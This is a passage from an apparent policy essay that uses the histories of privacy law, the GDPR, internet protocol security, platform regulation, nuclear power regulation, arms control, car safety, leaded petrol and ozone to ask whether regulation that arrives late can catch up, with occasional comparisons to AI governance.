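The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed websites to test whether self-regulation was working. When it announced the results of its first survey in June 1998, it said industry's efforts had "fallen short of what is needed to protect consumers". It asked Congress for a law to protect children's privacy, and Congress passed one that October. The FTC gave industry more time to protect everyone else's privacy through self-regulation.

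The FTC repeated the survey in early 2000 and this time also checked for four principles: telling people what a site collects, giving them a choice about further uses, letting them see and correct their data, and keeping the data secure. The figures come from the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000).

| | Random sample, 1998 | Random sample, 2000 | Busiest sites, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect personal information | 92% | 97% | 99% |
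| Post any privacy disclosure | 14% | 88% | 100% |
| Follow all four principles, at least in part | Not measured | 20% | 42% |
| Display a seal from a self-regulation scheme | Not measured | 8% | 45% |

Self-regulation had led most companies to publish something about privacy, but far fewer to offer meaningful protection. The FTC voted 3 to 2 to send Congress the report, which recommended a law based on the four principles. The law would use broad, technologically neutral terms and leave the details to an agency, much as Winter and Bullock now propose for AI.

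In a dissent published with the FTC report, Commissioner Orson Swindle argued that the agency had set a standard no numbers could meet. Swindle also cited reports that many companies were closing online services for children to avoid the burden of the new children's privacy rules. The objection about standards was fair, because nobody had said in 1997 what level of compliance would be enough. But the gap between 88% and 20% was so large that seeing a problem hardly required a stricter definition of success.

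Congress did not pass the law. In 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for broad legislation and chose to put more staff into enforcing existing law. The FTC could already sue a company that broke its own privacy promises. This made voluntary promises partly binding, but a company could avoid such suits by promising little. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating an earlier settlement.

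More than 26 years after the FTC's request, the United States still has no general federal privacy law. The closest attempt, a 2022 bill, passed a House committee 53 to 2 but never reached a vote of the full House, partly because Californians objected that it would override their state's stronger protections. California had passed its own law in 2018, and about twenty states now have general privacy laws. These laws cover much of what Congress left unregulated, but they also made it harder to agree on a single national rule.

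### What the GDPR cost, and who paid

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, and lets people see and delete the data companies hold about them. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

The most alarming study of the GDPR's effects, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It attributed the loss of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by about half. The loss wasn't limited to useless apps, since NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%.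 Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run, before counting any gain in privacy.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study probably overestimated how many apps the GDPR removed, because it had no control group of apps that the law did not affect. Without one, the effect of a change in Google's own store policies could look like an effect of the GDPR. The fall in new apps is still a warning, but the one-third figure is not a reliable measure of the law's effect.

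Another comparison suggests that the law changed less than either side expected. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) examined nearly two million Android apps from the British store and found little change in how many contained third-party trackers. A few large companies still controlled most of the tracking. The GDPR may therefore have discouraged new developers without much reducing tracking, the practice that most worried its supporters. CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) warns that weak regulation in general can impose compliance costs without changing behaviour.

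The GDPR's effects on websites grew over time. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites in 24 industries. Weekly visits were down 4.88% after three months and 10.02% after 18 months, with the losses concentrated among the smallest sites and sites people visit for pleasure. Use rose significantly at nearly a quarter of the sites. The losses deepened with enforcement rather than with the compliance deadline, so studies of the first few months may miss much of a law's effect.

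Investors also reacted. In a 2018 working paper, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect that May. They estimated that the law had reduced the number of weekly deals in the EU by about 18% and the average amount raised per deal by about 40%. Using American deals as a control group makes the study stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. But it covered only the first few months under the law, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

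Large companies benefited most clearly from the GDPR. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, reports that websites used fewer outside technology vendors after the law, while concentration among those vendors rose by 17%. Facebook and Google gained most. A website that is responsible for every company it shares data with has a reason to drop the small ones first, and a company with a large legal department can spread the cost of compliance over billions of users.

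None of these studies isolates the harm caused by regulating late. They measure what happened when Europe, which had had a weaker privacy law since 1995, applied a stricter one to an industry that already had giant companies. In 2000 there would have been fewer giant companies for such a law to favour, and fewer apps and websites that depended on tracking for their income. But compliance would also have burdened the young companies of that time, as Swindle's example of children's services suggests.

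### Security as an afterthought

The California report on frontier AI used the internet's early security weaknesses as a warning. Two of the most important weaknesses are in the systems that find websites and carry data to them.

The Domain Name System, which dates from 1983, translates a name such as a bank's web address into the numerical address of a computer. The original design had no way to check that an answer was genuine, so an attacker could forge one and send the bank's customers to a fake site. Steven Bellovin, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how to exploit the system in 1990 but held back his paper on it until 1995. Engineers published the first standard for signing answers, called DNSSEC, in 1997. That version proved impractical for large parts of the internet, and they replaced it in 2005. The top level of the system began using signatures only in 2010.

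By the mid-2020s, roughly a third of internet users had a service that checked these signatures, but only about one in twenty names ending in .com were signed. A website gains little from signing until most users check, and users gain little from checking until most websites sign. The Netherlands got around this by giving companies that register web addresses a discount for each signed name, and more than half of Dutch names are now signed. A subsidy of this kind would win over the hospitals in the example based on Arthur's model.

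The Border Gateway Protocol, introduced in 1989, lets networks announce which addresses they can reach. It originally had no way to verify these announcements. In 2008 Pakistan's main telecoms company tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally diverted much of the world's YouTube traffic for about two hours. Researchers at the American company BBN had designed a secure version of the protocol in the late 1990s, but the routers then in use weren't powerful enough to run it. A simpler fix, standardised in 2012, lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a record of which network may announce it. In May 2024 these records covered more than half of the routes in the older and still dominant addressing system. They confirm where a route ends but not the path to it, and hardly anyone has adopted the 2017 standard that would protect the whole path.

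The engineers who wrote these protocols were connecting a small number of research institutions that mostly trusted each other, so governments had less reason to require security at the start. A later law requiring the 1997 version of DNSSEC would have locked in an impractical design. Early funding for security research and purchasing rules for the government's own networks would have been easier to correct than a law.

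The US government's main early rule on internet security made that security worse. Until 2000 the rule restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies shipped weakened versions of their software abroad. Many web servers kept support for the weak encryption long after the restrictions ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use it to break into supposedly secure connections, and named the flaw FREAK.

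Late fixes can spread quickly when they cost little and a few companies control something that others depend on. About 40% of pages loaded in Firefox were encrypted at the beginning of 2016, and about 80% were four years later. By then, a non-profit organisation had started giving away the certificates that sites need for encryption, and Google's Chrome browser had begun to label unencrypted sites "not secure", though no law required either step.

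### Platforms and children

Legislators outside the United States have recently written broader rules for platforms, nearly two decades after Facebook opened to the public in 2006.

| Law | Passed | Main duties began | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | October 2022 | August 2023 for the largest platforms; February 2024 for others | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | October 2023 | March 2025 for illegal content; July 2025 for protecting children | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
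| Australia's social media age limit | November 2024 | 10 December 2025 | A$49.5 million |

The European and British laws mostly require platforms to assess and reduce risks, whereas Australia requires the main social networks to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The Australian rule is cruder but easier to check. In January 2026 the country's online safety regulator reported that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the rule's first weeks. The removals show that companies could act quickly once they faced a large fine, but fewer than 4.7 million children may have stopped using social media, because some had several accounts and others could open new ones with a false age.

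Enforcement in Europe has been slower. The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, more than three years after the law passed. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, broke the law. A preliminary finding lets the company respond before any fine.

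When age checks became compulsory in Britain in July 2025, many people downloaded software that makes them appear to be in another country. The communications regulator, Ofcom, began by acting mostly against smaller targets. In December 2025, it fined a pornography company £1 million for not having proper age checks. The message board 4chan, which Ofcom also fined, sued the regulator in an American court.

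By the time these laws arrived, most of the companies they covered were American, and the US government was prepared to defend them. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. A European law in 2005 would probably have met less resistance, but lawmakers then would not have known about smartphones, recommendation algorithms or endless scrolling.

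American law has also begun to change, mainly through the courts. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue Snap over a filter that displayed a driver's speed, because the claim concerned the company's own design rather than a user's post. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, 28 years after it struck down the indecency rule.

By waiting, legislators have learned less about how social media affects children than advocates of learning by doing would expect. Researchers still disagree about how much harm it does, partly because the companies hold most of the data. The European Commission fined X partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Australia's regulator, by contrast, arranged for independent academics to study the effects of the country's age limit from the beginning.

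## What happened when one nuclear agency had to promote and to regulate?

Unlike the commercial internet, nuclear power had a safety regulator before it had an industry. But from 1954 until the start of 1975, the law also required that regulator, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), to help the industry grow.

### One agency with three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology, with weapons and secrecy as the priorities. Congress loosened that monopoly in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies build reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the hurry to develop commercial nuclear power less to a shortage of electricity than to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead. The AEC now had to make weapons,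 promote nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers.

The AEC took safety seriously but treated growth as more urgent. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Because nobody had much experience with power reactors, the AEC judged each application separately and licensed plants in two steps. A company could start building once it had given "reasonable assurance" of safety, and could settle the remaining questions before it asked to operate the plant. This left room to learn during construction, but by the time the company applied to operate the plant, it had already spent most of the money needed to build it.

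The first serious dispute came in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor called a fast breeder within about 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, found too little information to be sure that the reactor would be safe there. The AEC refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan. The AEC's chairman announced that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony while the application was still under review. The commissioners then approved construction by three to one, and one of the majority explained that waiting "might delay a very important program". The reactor, Fermi 1, partly melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant, but the accident injured nobody.

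In 1957 Congress made the safeguards committee permanent by law. It also required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on reactor applications and to hold public hearings. The AEC opposed these changes but accepted them because they were part of a bill it badly wanted.

### A $7 billion accident and a $560 million limit

That bill was the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers had offered $60 million of cover per reactor, more than they offered any other industry, but reactor builders feared that a severe accident would cost far more. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois unless the government helped.

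The AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually called WASH-740, estimated the harm a major reactor accident could do. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory assumed that a fairly small power reactor about 30 miles from a major city released half of its radioactive fission products into the air. They estimated that the accident could kill anywhere from nobody to thousands of people, depending mainly on the weather. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* also gives the higher figures from a 1965 update, which the AEC did not make public until 1973.

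| | 1957 study | 1965 update |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Up to 3,400 | 45,000 |
| Injuries | Up to 43,000 | 100,000 |
| Property damage | Up to $7 billion | $17 billion |
| Private insurance plus government cover | $560 million | $560 million |

The act added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million of private cover and limited the industry's liability to the combined $560 million, about 8% of the worst-case damage estimated in the 1957 study. A congressional staff director had suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The AEC had wanted no limit on the government's share because nobody could estimate the damage reliably, but Senator Clinton Anderson did not want to give the industry a blank cheque. Congress could still vote more money after an accident.

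The experts willing to guess put the chance of the worst kind of accident at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The researchers warned that these estimates had no demonstrable basis in fact. At one in 100,000, $7 billion of damage averages $70,000 a year for each reactor. If the true chance were 100 times higher, the average would be $7 million. Insurers, who also had to cover smaller accidents, quoted $250,000 a year for the Dresden reactor.

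The act guaranteed victims some compensation, which a bankrupt utility could not have done. It also weakened the incentive that lawsuits give companies to prevent the worst accidents. Chet Holifield, the only member of the congressional committee to dissent, had warned in 1956 that the bill would encourage companies to take undue risks with public safety. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the subsidy through 2005 was worth at least as much as everything the AEC spent on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972, though the estimate is very uncertain.

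Congress wrote the act to last ten years but has kept renewing it, most recently in 2024, through the end of 2065. Reactor owners now fund most of the coverage themselves, through a shared pool that brings the total to roughly $16 billion.

### How a submarine reactor took over

In the early 1950s the US Navy developed a compact submarine reactor that used ordinary ("light") water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. The AEC then adapted a naval design for a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which started up in December 1957. No design was then clearly the best for producing electricity, and according to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

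General Electric and Westinghouse had both worked on the Navy's reactors. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a light-water plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to attract other buyers. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these contracts. But American utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. With each sale, more engineers gained training and more suppliers entered the market, the kind of increasing returns that Arthur modelled.

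Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make a gas-cooled design the world standard. France's Atomic Energy Commission sold the last such plant, to Spain, in 1967, and by the end of 1975 only Canada's heavy-water reactor still competed with light water, according to a history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) treats this as a case of lock-in, arguing that light water became dominant largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily, even though experts considered it inferior to other technologies.

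Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further and claims that light-water reactors blocked designs that were safer and cheaper. Sceptics can point to the poor performance of alternatives such as Fermi 1. Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado, was so unreliable that its owner closed it in 1989. Britain chose an advanced gas-cooled reactor of its own in 1965, but the first station it ordered, Dungeness B, did not supply electricity until 1983. Supporters of the lock-in claim can reply that these designs never had the Navy's money or as many chances to improve, and that Canada's reactors have worked well. The case that the Navy influenced the choice of reactor is therefore much stronger than the case that a better one was available.

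Safety rules later reinforced the lead of light-water reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975, wrote most of its reactor rules with those reactors in mind, so developers of other designs often had to ask for exemptions. In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write rules that would suit any type of reactor.

### Bigger reactors and unfinished tests

Manufacturers increased reactor sizes faster than anyone could gain experience with them. By the time Oyster Creek began operating in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger units. Most were at least 800 megawatts, but operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%.

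Larger reactors raised a new safety problem. Engineers were confident that if a small reactor lost its coolant and its fuel melted, the heavy building around it would keep the radioactivity in. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that they could no longer rely on the building for large reactors, so preventing a disaster depended on the emergency cooling system. The AEC had planned a test reactor to study such accidents, but the project was years behind. The AEC diverted money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, which it wanted to develop quickly.

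In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, which had a 12-foot core, so the test did not prove that the real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from its overseers in Congress, and quickly issued interim rules that forced some plants to run at lower temperatures. The hearings that followed took 135 days and revealed disagreements among the AEC's own experts.

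This was lab learning, in Gans's terms. It was available before utilities committed billions of dollars to large plants, but the AEC's promotional goals helped delay it.

### The split, and an accident four years later

In 1957, congressional staff considered separating promotion from regulation at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. By the early 1970s, critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. The oil crisis of 1973–74 gave President Nixon a different reason to reorganise, because he wanted an agency that could license plants faster. President Ford signed the law splitting the AEC on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The following January, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and another agency, which later became part of the Department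 of Energy, took over research and development.

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The operators misread the instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, so less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

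The AEC deserves some credit for this outcome, since it had approved the plant's construction and insisted on strong containment. But regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid little attention to small failures made worse by human error. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had collected and shared the lessons. Splitting the agency removed a conflict of interest, but the new regulator still lacked the information it needed.

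After the accident, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It required better training and control rooms, and made owners plan how to evacuate people within ten miles of a plant. These rules applied to existing plants and those under construction. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the NRC also required older plants to improve their fire protection. Engineers call such changes backfits.

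A late rule on emergency planning gave local governments a veto. New York State refused to take part in planning for the nearly finished Shoreham plant on Long Island because its officials believed people could not get off the island in time. Shoreham cost about $6 billion and never sold electricity commercially. In 1985 the NRC adopted a stricter test for backfits. Unless a backfit was necessary for adequate safety, the agency had to show that it would improve safety substantially and that the improvement justified the cost.

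### Did safety rules make nuclear power expensive?

American nuclear plants became far more expensive from the late 1960s to the 1980s, and economists have tried to work out how much of the increase regulation caused. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the analyst Charles Komanoff found that the real cost per kilowatt more than doubled for reactors completed between 1971 and 1978. He attributed the increase mainly to tighter safety rules, which regulators adopted as the number of reactors grew and experience exposed new problems.

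A later study, *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020), broke down costs by component and activity and found a wider mix of causes. More than half the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of this increase. The categories overlap, however, because a new rule can also create work for supervisors.

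International comparisons show that large cost increases were avoidable. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) studied 349 reactors in seven countries and found that costs rose much less in many of them and fell in South Korea. Critics objected that the study left out interest, which is a large expense when construction is slow. Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel (2015) compared France and the United States and found that costs fell with experience when the same firm built the same model again. American utilities had ordered many designs from many builders.

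These studies agree that regulation raised costs and that it was not the only cause. They disagree about how much of the increase it caused, and none can isolate its effect cleanly, because new rules, larger reactors and high interest rates came at about the same time. Atomic Insights points out that new orders had dried up five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have started the industry's decline. But the AEC had been tightening its rules since 1971, so regulation may still have contributed.

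In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that nuclear power was overregulated. He estimated that tighter rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, even after adjusting for inflation. Per unit of electricity, coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power, mostly through air pollution. A rule that makes a utility choose coal can therefore increase deaths even if it makes reactors safer, but the AEC and the NRC had little reason to count the deaths from coal.

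Others blame the timing of the rules. The AEC let companies build large reactors before it had tested the emergency cooling, and the results came when dozens of plants were half built. Changing a drawing costs little, but moving a cable in a finished building means tearing out walls and paying interest while the plant stands idle. Both views can be right, because a rule can be too strict and also come too late.

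The NRC approved the basic design of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and licensed them for construction and operation before the main work began. The reactors still opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The builders had little recent experience and started before the detailed designs were finished. Settling the safety rules early was therefore not enough to keep costs down.

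### A regulator told to encourage

Congress has begun to change the NRC's priorities. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut fees for companies seeking to license advanced reactors and set deadlines for some reviews. It also required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power or its benefits to society.

President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which set a capability goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and required it to revise its regulations. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes this as telling the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. In July 2026 the NRC proposed 553 pages of licensing changes, which Patel (2026) describes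 in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* as possibly the most consequential in a generation.

In October, the NRC completed the first major change to its reactor rules under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants can now use test results from military and Energy Department demonstration reactors, but they must explain any differences that could affect safety, and the NRC still makes its own assessment. This removes duplicated work without obviously lowering the safety standard. Another rule, which Newsroom America reported on 30 October, is meant to resolve most disputed licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months.

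In November the NRC also narrowed the role of the safeguards committee, whose warning about Fermi 1 the AEC had overridden in 1956. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and other issues most important to safety. The committee would still review a design as unusual as Fermi 1, so the change may simply save time on familiar ones. The greater risk is that officials with a deadline will decide too readily that a design is familiar.

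The NRC remains separate from the Energy Department, so this is not a return to the AEC. Government AI testing is organised more like the AEC was. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the ministry that promotes the AI industry, and its American counterpart belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. The conflict has mattered less so far because neither body licenses models. It would become more serious if either gained that power, as the AEC's did when it began to issue permits.

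### Do states accept limits only after reaching capability?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Under the Baruch Plan, named after the American delegate Bernard Baruch, no country could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and did not want to accept a limit while it was behind. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

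The main agreements came after the leading countries had what they wanted. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, all of which already had hydrogen bombs, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Public fear of radioactive fallout had helped persuade them to negotiate, and they could keep improving their weapons through underground tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to civilian technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

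Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped hold the number down, as did alliances and the cost of a weapons programme. Of the nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Limits on the largest arsenals have lasted less well. New START, which restricted the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, lapsed in February 2026, leaving their strategic weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972.

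The nuclear powers mostly built weapons first and accepted limits later, but most other countries did not. More than 180 states have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and almost none of them ever had any. South Africa was an exception. It built six bombs and dismantled them before joining in 1991. Even the superpowers sometimes accepted limits early. They agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, when neither had stationed any there.

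A country that is behind in AI could see an early limit as a way to keep it behind, which is how Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that such countries may still accept a limit if they get something in return, such as access to the technology for civilian use.

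## Do rules that come late catch up?

Nuclear arms control shows that governments can agree on limits late, but it offers few figures for judging how well late limits work. Safety and environmental rules offer better ones. Four measures show how far a late rule has caught up:

- **Regulatory lag:** the time between credible evidence of a harm and an enforced rule against it.
- **Prevention:** the share of later harm that the rule prevents.
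- **Permanent harm:** the damage during the lag that no rule can undo.
- **Cost of correction:** what it costs to change products and industries that grew up without the rule.

A rule can do well on one measure and badly on another. The four cases below had very different results.

| Case | Credible warning | First enforced rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety (US) | Mid-1950s: crash research | January 1968: first federal standards | About 12 years |
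| Leaded petrol (US) | 1925: a public hearing | 1973–76: first health-based limit, then court challenges | About 50 years |
| Ozone-depleting gases | 1974: a scientific hypothesis | January 1989: the Montreal Protocol takes effect | 15 years |
| Financial derivatives (US) | 1998: a regulator's warning and a near-collapse | March 2013: first compulsory clearing | 15 years |

The starting dates are judgement calls, because a credible warning is easier to recognise afterwards. For example, Congress's auditors warned about derivatives in 1994, and counting from that warning would make the lag 19 years.

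### Cars: a late rule that kept improving

By the mid-1950s, researchers at Cornell University had shown that many people died in crashes because they hit the inside of the car or were thrown out of it. Manufacturers knew about seat belts, padding and stronger door locks but mostly treated them as optional extras. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* made car safety a political issue in 1965, and Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966. By then, more than 1.5 million people had died on American roads.

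US road deaths fell from 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to 1.26 in 2023. The decline was not all due to the 1966 federal safety act. The rate had already fallen from 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1961 without any federal standards, although it was rising again in the years before the act.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2015), which sets the standards, estimated that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, including 27,621 in 2012 alone. About 21,700 people died in cars and light trucks that year, so the equipment prevented roughly 56% of the deaths that would otherwise have happened. The estimate includes equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily or before a standard required it, so it overstates what the rules achieved.

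The death rate for people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% over the same period, according to Safety+Health's *NHTSA*. A 56% cut alone would have left the rate at 44% of its 1960 level, but it fell to 19%, so other changes, such as better roads and less drink-driving, must have removed more than half of the remaining risk.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safer cars had saved few lives overall because people drove them less carefully. A 2003 study of seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found little sign of this.

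Most of the benefit came long after the act. Comparing the agency's total with an earlier estimate suggests that almost half the lives were saved in the last ten of those 53 years. The standards applied only to new cars, so drivers had to replace the old ones first. They also had to wear their belts, which only about one in seven did before 1984, when New York passed the first state law requiring it. By 2012, 86% did. Correcting the design of cars was fairly cheap. The agency estimated in 2004 that its standards had added about $840 to the cost of an average new car.

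### Leaded petrol: 50 years of use, and little learning

In the early 1920s General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stops engines from knocking. It soon poisoned workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that 80% of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. Producers paused, and the US government held a hearing in May 1925.

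A month before the hearing, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson gave a speech that anticipated the Collingridge dilemma. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed (Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). Producers resumed sales anyway. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), an equally effective alcohol additive was available, and experts at the time considered it cleaner.

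Learning by doing worked poorly for leaded gasoline. Millions of people breathed the exhaust for decades, but scientists learned little about what it did to them. Before the 1940s, no instrument could measure lead in small enough quantities. The lead industry also paid for most of the research and could stop scientists from publishing it. Independent researchers didn't show until the 1960s and 1970s that people's bodies contained hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution.

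The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its first health-based limit on lead in gasoline on 6 December 1973, and companies fought it in court until 1976. Two officials who drafted the rule describe the dispute in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009). Opponents warned that the rule would endanger as many as 50 refineries. Only one small, old refinery closed, supposedly because of the rule.

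The agency also had some luck. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to meet new limits on other pollutants, so new cars would have needed unleaded petrol anyway. Minnesota's legislature wanted to ban leaded petrol in the 1980s, but federal law pre-empted a state ban, so the state could only petition Congress. Federal regulators sharply tightened the national limit on lead in petrol in 1986.

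Once the rules took effect, they prevented most of the later harm. Between the late 1970s and 1999–2002, the share of young American children with elevated blood lead fell by 98%. But the rules came too late for people who had already grown up exposed to lead. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that by 2015 lead had lowered Americans' IQ by a total of about 824 million points, or two to three points per person. Lead also remains in city soil. Mielke found that children's blood lead fell in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, whose floods had covered contaminated ground with cleaner sediment.

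Many other countries were slow to learn from this experience. China was relatively quick. Researchers in Shanghai studied the problem between 1988 and 1996, the city began to phase out leaded petrol in 1997, and the national government banned it in July 2000. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share of Shanghai's children with elevated blood lead fell from 57.8% in 1997 to 5.8% in 2006. But 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002, and the last sales, in Algeria, ended in July 2021, 96 years after the American hearing. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021) cites an estimate that ending the use of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

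### Ozone: acting before the proof was complete

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in fridges and spray cans, were rising into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when the damage was still mainly a prediction. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

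Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. It originally required countries to halve their CFC production over about a decade. As the evidence grew, governments agreed to phase CFCs out completely, with rich countries stopping by 1996. The American rules on recombinant DNA also changed as scientists learned more, though those rules became looser.

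Countries have now phased out more than 99% of the production and use of the gases the Montreal Protocol controls, according to Meteorological Technology International. A presentation by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a UN estimate that action on CFCs prevents 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract.

The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly than industry changed, because CFCs stay in it for decades. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), reports that scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from a 2022 assessment, and the full version of the next one is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*. WMO (2026)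 ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, though weather also affects the hole's size in any one year.

Correcting the problem was affordable because companies found substitutes. Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion to help poorer ones switch to them. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

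### Derivatives: a rule that came after the crash

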